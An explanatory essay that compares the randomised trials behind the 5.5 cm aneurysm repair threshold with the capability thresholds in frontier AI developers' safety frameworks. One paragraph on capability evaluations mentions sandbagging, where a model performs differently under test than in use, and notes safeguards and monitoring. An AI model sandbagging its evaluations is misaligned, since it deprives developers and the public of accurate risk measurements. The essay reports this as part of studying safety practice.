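# The UK Small Aneurysm Trial and its 5.5 cm surgical threshold as a precedent for AI capability thresholds

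## What an aneurysm size threshold and an AI capability threshold are

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a widening of the main artery in the abdomen, usually without symptoms until it bursts. Surgeons decide whether to repair one largely by its width. A man with a 5.0 cm aneurysm has another scan in a few months, and is offered an operation if it grows past 5.5 cm. Doctors chose this threshold because randomised trials, the first of which was the UK Small Aneurysm Trial, found that operating earlier did not lengthen life. The artery itself does not change in any particular way at 5.5 cm.

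Companies that build the most capable AI models now set similar thresholds, called capability thresholds. Each describes a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. The surgical and AI thresholds are both action thresholds, values of a measured quantity above which people intervene and below which they hold back. Vascular surgeons have used theirs for more than twenty-five years, and AI developers have used theirs for about three. No one seems to have published this comparison before.

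### Aneurysms, rupture and repair

The abdominal aorta of a healthy adult is about 2 cm wide, and doctors call it an aneurysm once it reaches 3 cm. Most people who have one are men over 65, and smoking is the main avoidable cause. An aneurysm forms when the artery wall loses some of its elastic tissue and bulges under the pressure of the blood. By Laplace's law, the tension in the wall of a tube equals the pressure inside it multiplied by the radius, so an aorta that has widened from 2 cm to 6 cm carries about three times the tension at the same blood pressure, in a weakened wall. This is a physical reason to measure diameter, though diameter is far from the only thing that matters.

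Rupture means that the aneurysm bursts. The aorta carries blood from the heart at full arterial pressure, so a tear can spill a fatal amount into the abdomen within minutes. Around four in five people whose aneurysm ruptures die, many before they reach a hospital. Of those who have surgery, roughly a third die within a month. Warning signs, if there are any, seldom leave much time, so preventing these deaths requires operating on people who feel well.

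Elective repair, meaning planned surgery on an unruptured aneurysm, comes in two forms. In open repair, the surgeon cuts into the abdomen, clamps the aorta to stop blood flow, opens the aneurysm and sews in a synthetic fabric tube. Clamping strains the heart and can deprive the kidneys of blood, and about three to five in every hundred patients die within a month. In endovascular repair, the surgeon passes a folded graft up through an artery in the groin and opens it inside the aneurysm, so that blood flows through the graft and no longer presses on the weak wall. Early deaths fall to one or two in a hundred, but the graft can later leak or slip, so patients need scans for years and some need further procedures. Some aortas are also the wrong shape to hold this kind of graft.

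Surgeons don't operate on every aneurysm because of those early deaths. Among a hundred men with 4.5 cm aneurysms, perhaps one will have a rupture in the coming year, and quite possibly none. Open repair on all hundred would kill three or more within weeks. This one-year comparison understates the benefit of surgery, because the risk of rupture recurs every year and grows with the aneurysm, while a man runs the risk of surgery once. But many of these men are in their seventies and will die of something else before a rupture. Waiting also leaves the surgeon able to operate next year, while a fatal operation can't be undone.

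The alternative to immediate surgery is surveillance, in which patients have regular scans and surgeons repair the aneurysm if it reaches the set size or if a secondary trigger appears, such as fast growth or pain. At some diameter above 3 cm, the risk of rupture reaches the break-even risk, the level at which acting now and waiting have equal expected harm. A good size threshold is close to that diameter.

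### How a frontier AI safety framework works

The AI industry calls the most capable models of the day "frontier" models, and a frontier AI safety framework is a company's written policy on the severe risks they pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. Such policies were voluntary at first, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

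Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if it can trace a plausible causal path from that capability to severe harm and can build tests that measure the risk. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A ruptured aneurysm fits that last condition fairly well. If the damage came on slowly and doctors could treat it afterwards, they would have much less reason to act on a measurement in advance.

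Next the developer describes how capable a model would have to be to make the harm materially more likely. The description is usually based on uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model, compared with a stated baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For the more demanding of its two biological thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. Uplift is easy to confuse with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from other developers' models. As rivals release strong models, a new model's marginal risk can shrink even while its uplift over the fixed 2021 or 2023 baseline keeps growing.

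Capability evaluations are tests and expert assessments of what a model can do. Their results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get the model's best performance. Without enough of that effort, a strong model can score no better than a weak one. Models may also perform differently under test than in ordinary use, a problem known as sandbagging. OpenAI says it will either find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

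The last element is the safeguards, which are misuse filters, monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI requires them at two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had met the cyber threshold.

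Anthropic instead lists its own planned measures for each threshold in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They mostly describe an argument that a developer should be able to make. At the lower biological threshold, for instance, a developer should make a strong case that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. A developer that has crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds still has to work out what safety requires, whereas a surgeon who reads 5.6 cm on a scan knows what to discuss with the patient. For the lower biological threshold, however, Anthropic does name a set of protections that it will maintain or improve.

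### The thresholds in their current wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further, but two weeks later it was still judging Astra by the existing cyber threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from April. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that version added a set of Tracked Capability Levels and merged the sections on AI research and misaligned models. The Google column below gives the levels from version 3.0.

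| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Higher: replaces the scarce expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. (Both also cover chemical weapons.) | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention. | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
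| Cyber | No threshold. | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal. | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months. | Has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or can do the work of any Google AI research team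 at comparable cost. |

The blank in the cyber row is striking because cyber is where OpenAI first reached its Critical level. The companies are much closer to each other in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI both separate help for people with basic training from help with something new. Anthropic describes the second as a case where a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and where the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

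In the AI research row, Anthropic explains a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, so the effective scale of the models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. OpenAI's Critical level corresponds to five times the pace of 2024, which on the same example figures would be 9 to the power of 5, or about 59,000 times in a year. The two companies start from different baselines, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, and OpenAI also has an earlier threshold, its High level. On the same trend, though, Anthropic's threshold would be reached well before OpenAI's Critical level. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared its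 own threshold already crossed, based on what it expected from future models.

### The parts of an action threshold

Any action threshold has six parts: a quantity that someone measures, a risk that rises with it, an intervention with drawbacks, a schedule for checking, someone who decides, and a way to revise the threshold. Several are already standard headings in AI policies. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies' policies cover accountability, twelve cover updates, nine cover how often to evaluate, and seven cover elicitation.

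Doctors measure an aneurysm by its diameter in centimetres, and they know roughly how the risk of rupture rises with diameter because researchers have followed thousands of patients and counted the ruptures. AI developers have no comparable single measure of capability. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so in practice it relies on a changing set of test results and expert judgement about what they add up to. Developers also have to infer how capability relates to risk. OpenAI does this from threat models, and accepts that it may need substantial safeguards against harms that nobody has yet suffered.

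An intervention needs a threshold only if it has drawbacks; otherwise it could be used in every case. Aneurysm repair kills some patients, and AI safeguards use computing power and cause delays. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored, and the company also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. A filter that blocks dangerous biology can block a vaccine researcher, which is presumably why Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters.

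Aneurysms grow between scans and developers improve their models between evaluations, so a prudent rule triggers action before danger is likely, with a safety margin wide enough to cover growth between checks and measurement error. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which is close to the interval between scans for a man near the surgical threshold. It also analyses a newly released model separately if it judges the model significantly more capable than those already covered. For a model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks, it allows itself 30 days to do the same. OpenAI evaluates models during development and again before release.

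A surgeon recommends whether to operate, but the patient decides and bears the risks of both rupture and surgery. AI developers also decide for themselves whether to go ahead, but most of the harm would fall on other people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's arrangements for relying heavily on internal judgement and providing little accountability to outsiders.

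Medical societies convene committees to revise their guidelines as new results come in from trials and patient registries, but surgeons have kept to 5.5 cm for men since the results of the small-aneurysm trials were published. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new text and a log of the differences by the day it takes effect. Five versions of the policy took effect between February and July 2026, and two of them changed the definition of the AI research threshold.

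## How the small aneurysm trials were run and what they found

The 5.5 cm threshold has lasted because of four randomised trials, which enrolled 3,314 people with small aneurysms from 1991 onwards. In each trial, researchers randomly assigned patients to an early operation or surveillance and compared deaths between the two groups. AI developers have no evidence of this kind for their capability thresholds. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial reported first, in 1998. The other three made much the same comparison with fitter patients or a less invasive operation.

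### What surgeons believed before 1991

Surgeons have repaired abdominal aneurysms since 1951, and by the 1960s they had good reason to operate on large ones. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Hertzer, 2017) describes how the surgeon Szilagyi compared patients whose aneurysms were wider than 6 cm. After five years, 49% of those who had open repair were alive, against 17% of those who were only observed. Szilagyi did not assign patients at random, so the gap was probably due partly to healthier people getting the operation. But the gap was large, and among patients too ill for surgery, ruptures caused more deaths than heart attacks. Surgeons came to agree that they should repair large aneurysms in anyone fit enough for the operation.

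Doctors disagreed about small aneurysms, largely because they had two incompatible sets of figures for the risk of rupture. Filardo, Powell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Surgery for small asymptomatic abdominal aortic aneurysms* that a panel at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reviewed the literature in 1991 and found reports from referral hospitals that aneurysms of 5 cm or less ruptured at 3% to 5% a year. Studies of whole populations put the rate below 1%. Referral hospitals tend to see the aneurysms that hurt or that worry a family doctor, so their figures were probably too high. Early reports also put the growth of small aneurysms at about 0.4 cm a year, roughly twice what the population studies suggested.

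The assumed rupture rate largely determined the choice of treatment. At 4% a year, nearly one small aneurysm in five would rupture within five years, and an operation that killed 5% of patients would be easy to justify. At 1% a year, about one in twenty would rupture in that time, and the operation would kill about as many people as it saved.

The risk of the operation was also uncertain. Hertzer reported that the death rate after planned repair at referral centres fell from about 7% in 1963–1980 to 4% in the 1980s and 2% in the 1990s. Results outside those centres could be much worse. In New York State in the mid-1980s, the death rate was 5.6% for the surgeons who did the most repairs and 11% for those who did the fewest. Surgeons could cite published figures to support either operating at 4.5 cm or waiting, and nobody knew which was safer, so it was reasonable to randomise patients.

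### The design of the UK trial

Between 1991 and 1995, 93 British hospitals enrolled 1,090 people aged 60 to 76 who had symptomless aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.5 cm and were fit enough for planned surgery. Their average age was 69, and their aneurysms averaged 4.6 cm. An automated system assigned 563 people to early open repair and 527 to surveillance. It concealed the next assignment from the enrolling doctors, because a doctor who expected the next patient to go to surgery might have held back someone frail.

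Surgeons aimed to operate on the early-surgery group within three months. Patients in the surveillance group had an ultrasound scan every six months, or every three months once their aneurysm reached 5.0 cm. Surgeons recommended repair if the aneurysm passed 5.5 cm, grew by more than 1 cm in a year, or became tender. The trial therefore compared early surgery with surveillance followed by surgery if needed, and did not test surgery against no surgery or 5.5 cm against another threshold.

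The main outcome was death from any cause. Patients and surgeons knew who had had an operation, which could bias judgements about why somebody died but could hardly bias the count of deaths. Counting every death also gave deaths from rupture and deaths from surgery equal weight. If the investigators had counted only ruptures, early surgery would have looked better than it was. The disadvantage is that people in their seventies die of many causes unrelated to the aorta, so a trial needs more patients to detect a difference.

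The investigators analysed patients by the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received, a method called intention to treat. Of the 563 people in the early-surgery group, 520 had the operation, nine died before it, 21 were found unfit for it and 13 refused it. Leaving out those 43 would have removed some of the sickest people from that group only.

An independent committee monitored the results under stopping rules that would have ended the trial if one policy had proved clearly worse. Such rules have to be set carefully in a trial like this, because operative deaths occur soon after surgery, while the ruptures that surgery prevents would have occurred over years. A committee that looked only at the first year's deaths could have stopped the trial before early surgery had time to show any benefit.

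### The 1998 results

*Mortality results for randomised controlled trial of early elective surgery* (1998) reported the main findings. After an average of 4.6 years, 309 patients had died. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the early-surgery group divided by the rate in the surveillance group, was 0.94. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.75 to 1.17. Early surgery might therefore have cut the death rate by as much as a quarter or raised it by as much as a sixth. Deaths in the two groups did not differ significantly at two, four or six years, and the overall result did not change with age, sex or the starting size of the aneurysm.

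In the early-surgery group, 5.8% of patients died within 30 days of surgery. (Later reports from the trial give 5.5% and 5.0%.) Aneurysms under surveillance ruptured at a rate of only 1.0% a year. Survival in the early-surgery group dropped steeply at the start and stayed below that of the surveillance group for about three years, after which it was higher.

Rough arithmetic shows why the survival curves crossed at about three years. Of every 100 people in the early-surgery group, about 92 had the operation and five died of it almost immediately. Of every 100 under surveillance, ruptures at 1% a year would kill about two in three years, since four in five ruptures are fatal. If we assume that half of the surveillance group had also had surgery by then, a 6% death rate from the operation adds three more deaths, bringing the total to five, the same as in the early-surgery group.

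Surveillance postponed the risk of surgery more often than it removed it, though patients who died from a delayed operation had still lived the years before it. By the end of the trial, surgeons had operated on 321 of the 527 surveillance patients, or 61%. Venous News' *12-year UK SAT results justifies surveillance policy* lists the reasons: 190 aneurysms had grown past 5.5 cm, 65 had become tender and 18 had grown too fast. The secondary triggers, tenderness and fast growth, thus accounted for about three in ten of these 273 operations. Another 38 patients had surgery outside the rules of the trial.

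Most deaths in the trial also had little to do with aneurysms. Of the 496 people who had died by August 2001, only 31 died of a rupture, so replacing surveillance with early surgery could change the overall death rate only modestly, even if the surgery went well.

The trial's planners assumed that 2% of patients would die within 30 days of surgery and that 2% of aneurysms under surveillance would rupture each year. Surgery turned out to be nearly three times as deadly as they assumed, and rupture half as common. Both errors made early surgery look better than it was. The 2% figure for operative deaths matches what Hertzer reports for referral centres in the 1990s, but a trial spread over 93 hospitals was likely to include less practised surgeons. Without the trial, surgeons who set their threshold from the planners' estimates would probably have operated on many smaller aneurysms. AI developers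 are setting capability thresholds from estimates of this kind.

Early surgery was also more expensive for the health service, costing £4,978 per patient over the first 18 months compared with £3,914 for surveillance, according to Cochrane's *Surgery for small abdominal aortic aneurysms that do not cause symptoms*, a review by an international network that assesses medical evidence. However, Filardo and colleagues note that early-surgery patients rated their own health a little better and reported less worsening of pain.

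### Follow-up at eight and twelve years

Only 28% of the patients had died when active follow-up ended in June 1998, so the investigators kept recording deaths until August 2001, an average of eight years after enrolment. This time the results tended to favour early surgery. Vascular News' *No life years gained from early surgery* gives 242 deaths in the early-surgery group and 254 in the smaller surveillance group, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00). At eight years, mortality was about seven percentage points lower in the early-surgery group.

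Average survival hardly differed, at 6.7 years with early surgery and 6.5 years with surveillance. The two findings are compatible because of when the deaths occurred. A patient who died from surgery in the first month lost all the years they would otherwise have lived, while a patient whom surgery saved from a rupture in year seven had gained only a year or two by the end of follow-up. A single hazard ratio does not show this pattern because it averages a period when early surgery raised the death rate with a period when it lowered it. Filardo and colleagues give the same caution about the trial's long-term figures.

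More people in the early-surgery group gave up smoking soon after joining the trial. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports the investigators' suggestion that this might explain the group's late survival advantage. A major operation may well persuade people to quit. If that was the cause, the extra years came from quitting, which people can do without surgery. Roger Greenhalgh, who led the trial, was more guarded. He described the benefit as weak, noted that it appeared at eight years but not at two, four or six, and called the lifestyle explanation "pure speculation".

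Looser surveillance may also have contributed. The rate of fatal and non-fatal ruptures combined was 1.6% a year up to June 1998 and 3.2% a year afterwards, when doctors no longer had to follow the trial's rules. It would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to that, because by then the people with unrepaired aneurysms were older, and many presumably had large aneurysms or were too ill for surgery.

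To find out whether the late advantage was real, the investigators followed the patients again until November 2005. *Final 12-year follow-up of surgery versus surveillance* (Powell, Brown and colleagues, 2007) reported that 63.9% of the early-surgery group and 67.3% of the surveillance group had died after 12 years. The unadjusted hazard ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.04 according to Venous News. The four extra years of data weakened the case for a late benefit but didn't rule one out, because a death rate a fifth lower with early surgery would still fit the figures. Early surgery still cost 17% more, or £1,326 per patient.

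Powell and colleagues also checked whether waiting had made the eventual operation more dangerous, since the patients were then older and had larger aneurysms. Within 30 days of planned surgery, 6.3% of the surveillance patients died, compared with 5.0% of the early-surgery patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the surveillance group had now had a repair. Nearly all the rest had died without one, and only 11 of the original 1,090 people were still alive with an unrepaired aneurysm. The patients died at about twice the rate of other people of their age and sex, even after successful repairs. Powell concluded that everyone with an aneurysm should get help to reduce their risk of heart disease and stroke.

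### The American trial of open repair

A surgeon with a 2% operative death rate could fairly object that the British trial had tested early surgery at its worst. The Aneurysm Detection and Management (ADAM) trial, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, came close to answering that objection. Lederle and colleagues published its results in 2002 in *Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms*.

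ADAM enrolled 1,136 people aged 50 to 79 with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.4 cm, and assigned 569 to immediate open repair and 567 to surveillance. Surveillance worked much as it did in the British trial, with scans every six months and repair if the aneurysm reached 5.5 cm, grew quickly or caused symptoms. But the investigators chose patients more strictly, excluding anyone at high surgical risk, anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous six months, and anyone likely to die of another serious illness within five years. Partly as a result, only 2.1% of the immediate-repair group died within 30 days of surgery and 2.7% died of the operation in total, which was close to what the UK planners had hoped for.

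Early surgery still did not improve survival. Over an average of 4.9 years, 25.1% of the immediate-repair group died, compared with 21.5% of the surveillance group. The hazard ratio was 1.21 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.54), which if anything favored surveillance. Although surgery was safer, it had less to offer these patients because rupture was also rarer. Aneurysms ruptured in 11 surveillance patients, a rate of 0.6% a year, and seven of those patients died. Surgeons eventually repaired the aneurysms of 62% of the surveillance group.

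More patients died after immediate repair, but the operation probably did not go on causing deaths for years. Deaths related to the aneurysm, including deaths from repairing it, were 3.0% with immediate repair and 2.6% with surveillance. That accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.6 percentage points between the groups, and chance is the most likely explanation for most of the rest. The long-term British results differed by a similar amount in the opposite direction, which is another reason to give little weight to either difference.

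Canadian researchers started a third trial of open repair, but it stopped after enrolling only 104 patients, too few to be of use.

### Two trials of endovascular repair

By the early 2000s, surgeons could use endovascular repair, which killed far fewer patients than open repair. If early deaths had cancelled the benefit of open repair, endovascular repair ought to have a better chance of beating surveillance. One research group in Italy and another in the United States tested this.

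Cao, De Rango and colleagues (2011) reported the Italian trial in *Comparison of Surveillance Versus Aortic Endografting for Small Aneurysm Repair (CAESAR)*. Between 2004 and 2008 they enrolled 360 people aged 50 to 79 with aneurysms of 4.1 to 5.4 cm, and assigned 182 to immediate endovascular repair and 178 to surveillance. One person died from the early procedure, and two people under surveillance had ruptures. By 54 months, an estimated 14.5% of the early-repair group and 10.1% of the surveillance group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

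According to Skyscape, a publisher of clinical reference material, CAESAR's published hazard ratio of 0.76 (0.30 to 1.93) compares surveillance with early repair, the reverse of the order in the other trials. Read in their order, it would seem to favour early repair, although more of the early-repair group died. Inverting it to match them gives about 1.32 (0.52 to 3.33).

The Italian investigators also found a disadvantage of waiting that the earlier trials could not have shown. An endovascular graft has to be anchored in a stretch of healthy artery, and an aneurysm can change shape as it grows. Within three years, about one in six of the surveillance patients might become unsuitable for endovascular repair and need open surgery, the riskier of the two operations. Three in five would need a repair of some kind by then.

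The American trial, PIVOTAL, enrolled 728 people with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.0 cm and assigned 366 to early endovascular repair and 362 to surveillance. Fifteen people died in each group over an average of 20 months, as Vascular News reported in *Early EVAR and surveillance appear to be safe for small aneurysms*. The hazard ratio for death was 1.01 (0.49 to 2.07).

PIVOTAL's main outcome was rupture or death related to the aneurysm. Kenneth Ouriel, one of the investigators, argued in Endovascular Today that counting deaths from every cause makes the effect of treatment harder to detect, and that a committee could decide which deaths were related to the aneurysm. The argument is sound in principle, but only two people in each group had a rupture or an aneurysm-related death. The confidence interval for that comparison ran from 0.14 to 7.06, so early repair could have cut the risk to about a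 seventh or raised it about sevenfold. Ouriel concluded that both policies protected patients for at least three years. That is a generous reading, because the average follow-up was less than two years.

Both endovascular trials stopped early. According to its registry record, AI Analytics' *Comparison of Surveillance Versus Aortic Endografting for Small Aneurysm Repair*, CAESAR stopped because recruitment was slow and there were fewer deaths and complications than expected, so it would have needed more patients than planned. MedPath's *Positive Impact of Endovascular Options for Treating Aneurysms Early (PIVOTAL)* lists the American trial as terminated. Medtronic, which makes the grafts, paid for PIVOTAL and held its data. Another manufacturer, Cook Medical, funded CAESAR until withdrawing in 2006. Any bias from this funding would probably have favoured early repair, but neither trial's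 findings favoured it.

The figures below come mainly from Hertzer and from Filardo and colleagues. All the hazard ratios compare early repair with surveillance, so a number below 1 favours early repair.

| | UK Small Aneurysm Trial | ADAM | CAESAR | PIVOTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,090 | 1,136 | 360 | 728 |
| Women | 188 | about 10 | 15 | 97 |
| Aneurysm diameter | 4.0–5.5 cm | 4.0–5.4 cm | 4.1–5.4 cm | 4.0–5.0 cm |
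| Early operation | Open | Open | Endovascular | Endovascular |
| Deaths within 30 days of early repair | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% | Under 1% |
| Typical follow-up | 4.6 years (first report) | 4.9 years | 32 months | 20 months |
| Surveillance group later repaired | 61% | 62% | 48% | 31% |
| Hazard ratio for death | 0.94 (0.75–1.17) | 1.21 (0.95–1.54) | 1.32 (0.52–3.33) | 1.01 (0.49–2.07) |

### The Cochrane review

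Cochrane published its first review of early surgery for small aneurysms in 1999, when only the British trial had reported, and has updated it four times. The 2020 update covers all four trials, and a search up to July 2019 found no new ones. The update does not pool all the results into a single estimate, because open and endovascular repair carry such different early risks.

For open repair, pooling the individual records of the 2,226 patients in the British and American trials gave a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18), almost exactly no difference. The evidence was rated as high certainty. The result did not vary detectably with the patient's age or with the size of the aneurysm within the range the trials covered. The two trials' estimates had pointed in opposite directions. Pooling them narrowed the uncertainty, though a benefit or harm of around 17% would still fit the data.

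The early harm is clearer than any later effect. In the 2012 edition of the review, Filardo and colleagues calculated that early open surgery raised the odds of dying within a year by 60%, with a confidence interval of 10% to 132%. By six years the increase was 11%, which they could not distinguish from chance.

For endovascular repair, the 2020 review found no sign that early treatment helped at 12 months, but this evidence was rated as low certainty, and there were no long-term data from either trial. Costs in one of the trials show how short follow-up can mislead. At six months, early repair had cost about $28,000 more per patient than surveillance, but by four years the difference was under $3,000 and could have been due to chance.

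Two of the review's authors had helped run trials it assessed, Powell as an investigator in the British trial and David Ballard in ADAM. They declared this, and in 2012 two other authors extracted the data while Powell and Ballard only cross-checked it. Reviewers also have little room to interpret deaths from any cause favourably. Vascular surgeons have accepted the results widely enough that *Ruptured AAA*, a 2024 paper on treating aneurysms, describes the four trials as the cornerstone of the European and American guidelines.

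### Which patients the results cover

Only about one in ten participants was a woman, and ADAM, which recruited American veterans, had almost none. In the British trial, ruptures caused 14% of deaths among women and 5% among men, and Hertzer reports that women under surveillance had about four times the men's risk of rupture. Yet in Cochrane's pooled data, early surgery made no clear difference to women's survival (hazard ratio 0.84, 0.62 to 1.11). The higher rupture risk is a good reason to suspect that women need repair at a smaller diameter, and guidelines now give them a lower threshold, but none of the four trials tested one. The trials also had few participants from ethnic minorities, and Cochrane calls for research on both groups.

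All the participants were fit enough for surgery when they joined, so the effect of waiting on frailer patients still needs to be tested. Waiting might help them even more, because the operation is more dangerous for them. However, Filardo and colleagues mention a later analysis of the British trial in which the least fit patients appeared to benefit most from early surgery. That result was not statistically significant and may well be chance.

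The patients under surveillance also attended their scans, and trial staff made sure that someone acted on the results. The American College of Cardiology's *Aneurysm Detection and Management Veterans Affairs Cooperative Study* (2010) cautions that nobody knows whether ADAM's findings apply where surveillance is less rigorous. Writing about PIVOTAL, Ouriel similarly argued that patients who miss their scans have no safe option, because surveillance cannot protect them and an endovascular graft also needs regular scans. Cochrane found that even in the two open-surgery trials, most ruptures in the surveillance groups happened in aneurysms that had already passed the threshold for repair.

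## Where the 5.5 cm figure came from and how a break-even point is calculated

The investigators who planned the UK Small Aneurysm Trial chose 5.5 cm before they had any results. Greenhalgh (1995), in *The UK Small Aneurysm Trial*, set out the design, including the size range of 4.0 to 5.5 cm, three years before the trial reported. Surgeons largely agreed that large aneurysms needed repair, so few would have randomised a patient with a 6.5 cm aneurysm. The top of the range was roughly where that agreement began. For the same reason, patients under surveillance had surgery if their aneurysms outgrew the range. When the trial found no benefit from operating earlier, surgeons adopted 5.5 cm as their threshold.

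At least one British screening programme already used a higher threshold. *Is surgery necessary for abdominal aortic aneurysm less than 6 cm* (1993) reports that the programme recommended repair only if an aneurysm reached 6 cm, grew by 1 cm in a year or caused symptoms. Screening found 356 people with aneurysms, of whom 124 met at least one of these criteria. Of the other 232, one (0.4%) died of a rupture. The paper compared this with a 1% to 8% risk from planned surgery and concluded that repair below 6 cm was unnecessary. The comparison is weak because the programme had no control group and the calculation omits the surgical risk for people whose aneurysms would later reach the limit. But if the UK Small Aneurysm Trial had tested aneurysms up to 6.0 cm and found the same result, surgeons would quite possibly be using 6.0 cm as the threshold today.

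### What the trials left untested

Patients in the four trials did about equally well with early repair and with surveillance, which is good evidence that waiting until 5.5 cm is safe. No trial had a group whose surgeons waited until 6.0 cm, so we don't know whether patients would have done better, worse or the same with that threshold.

People often read more into the trials than this. *The – Not So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* (Kontopodis, Pantidis and colleagues, 2016) says the two trials of open surgery determined the "exact cut-off value" at which the risk of rupture exceeds the risk of surgery, though it criticises the threshold on other grounds. The surgeon Anders Wanhainen disagrees in *men with AAAs <5.5 cm should NOT undergo elective repair* (2024). He accepts the evidence against early repair but says the trials "do not address when repair is actually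 indicated".

The committee that reviewed the evidence for England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) agreed with Wanhainen. In NICE's *Thresholds for abdominal aortic aneurysm repair*, the committee observed that the evidence showed at which sizes surgeons should not operate, but not the size at which they should. No clinical study it reviewed had tested a threshold above 5.5 cm. The committee therefore chose the weaker recommendation that doctors "consider" surgery at 5.5 cm, rather than "offer" it. Members also worried that "offer" might push surgeons into operating on people too old or ill to benefit.

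The same caution shaped two other decisions. The committee discussed telling doctors not to consider surgery below 4.0 cm, which hardly anyone would dispute. It decided against this because readers might infer that they should consider surgery above 4.0 cm, the same mistake people make with 5.5 cm. NICE also set no separate threshold for women, although their aneurysms rupture more often. The committee had no robust evidence that 5.5 cm was the best threshold for men, and was reluctant to add a second unproven number.

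Surgeons have set thresholds for other arteries on even less evidence. The iliac arteries branch off the lower end of the aorta and can also form aneurysms. *Isolated Iliac Artery Aneurysm* describes a series of 244 iliac aneurysms under surveillance at the Cleveland Clinic. None ruptured or caused symptoms, and the surgeons proposed repair at 3.5 cm. Another group proposed 4 cm because ruptures below that size were rare. Neither group measured how the risk of rupture rises with diameter, which a break-even calculation requires. Although none of the 244 aneurysms in the Cleveland series ruptured, the true risk over the same period could still be as high as 1.2%.

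### Results by aneurysm size

If early surgery becomes beneficial above some diameter, the benefit should appear first among patients with the largest aneurysms in the trials. There was a hint of this in the British trial. Among patients whose aneurysms measured 4.9 to 5.5 cm at the start, the hazard ratio was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the whole trial. Taken at face value, this result means that early surgery cut the death rate in this group by about a fifth, and that the break-even diameter might be below 5.5 cm.

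The evidence for that is poor. The test for interaction, which checks whether the effect of surgery varied with aneurysm size, gave a p-value of 0.26. If size made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in four. The group was also small. If it had about a third of the trial's 309 deaths, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 1.16, so surgery might have nearly halved the death rate or raised it by a sixth. Pooling the British and American patients weakened the pattern, with a p-value of 0.39.

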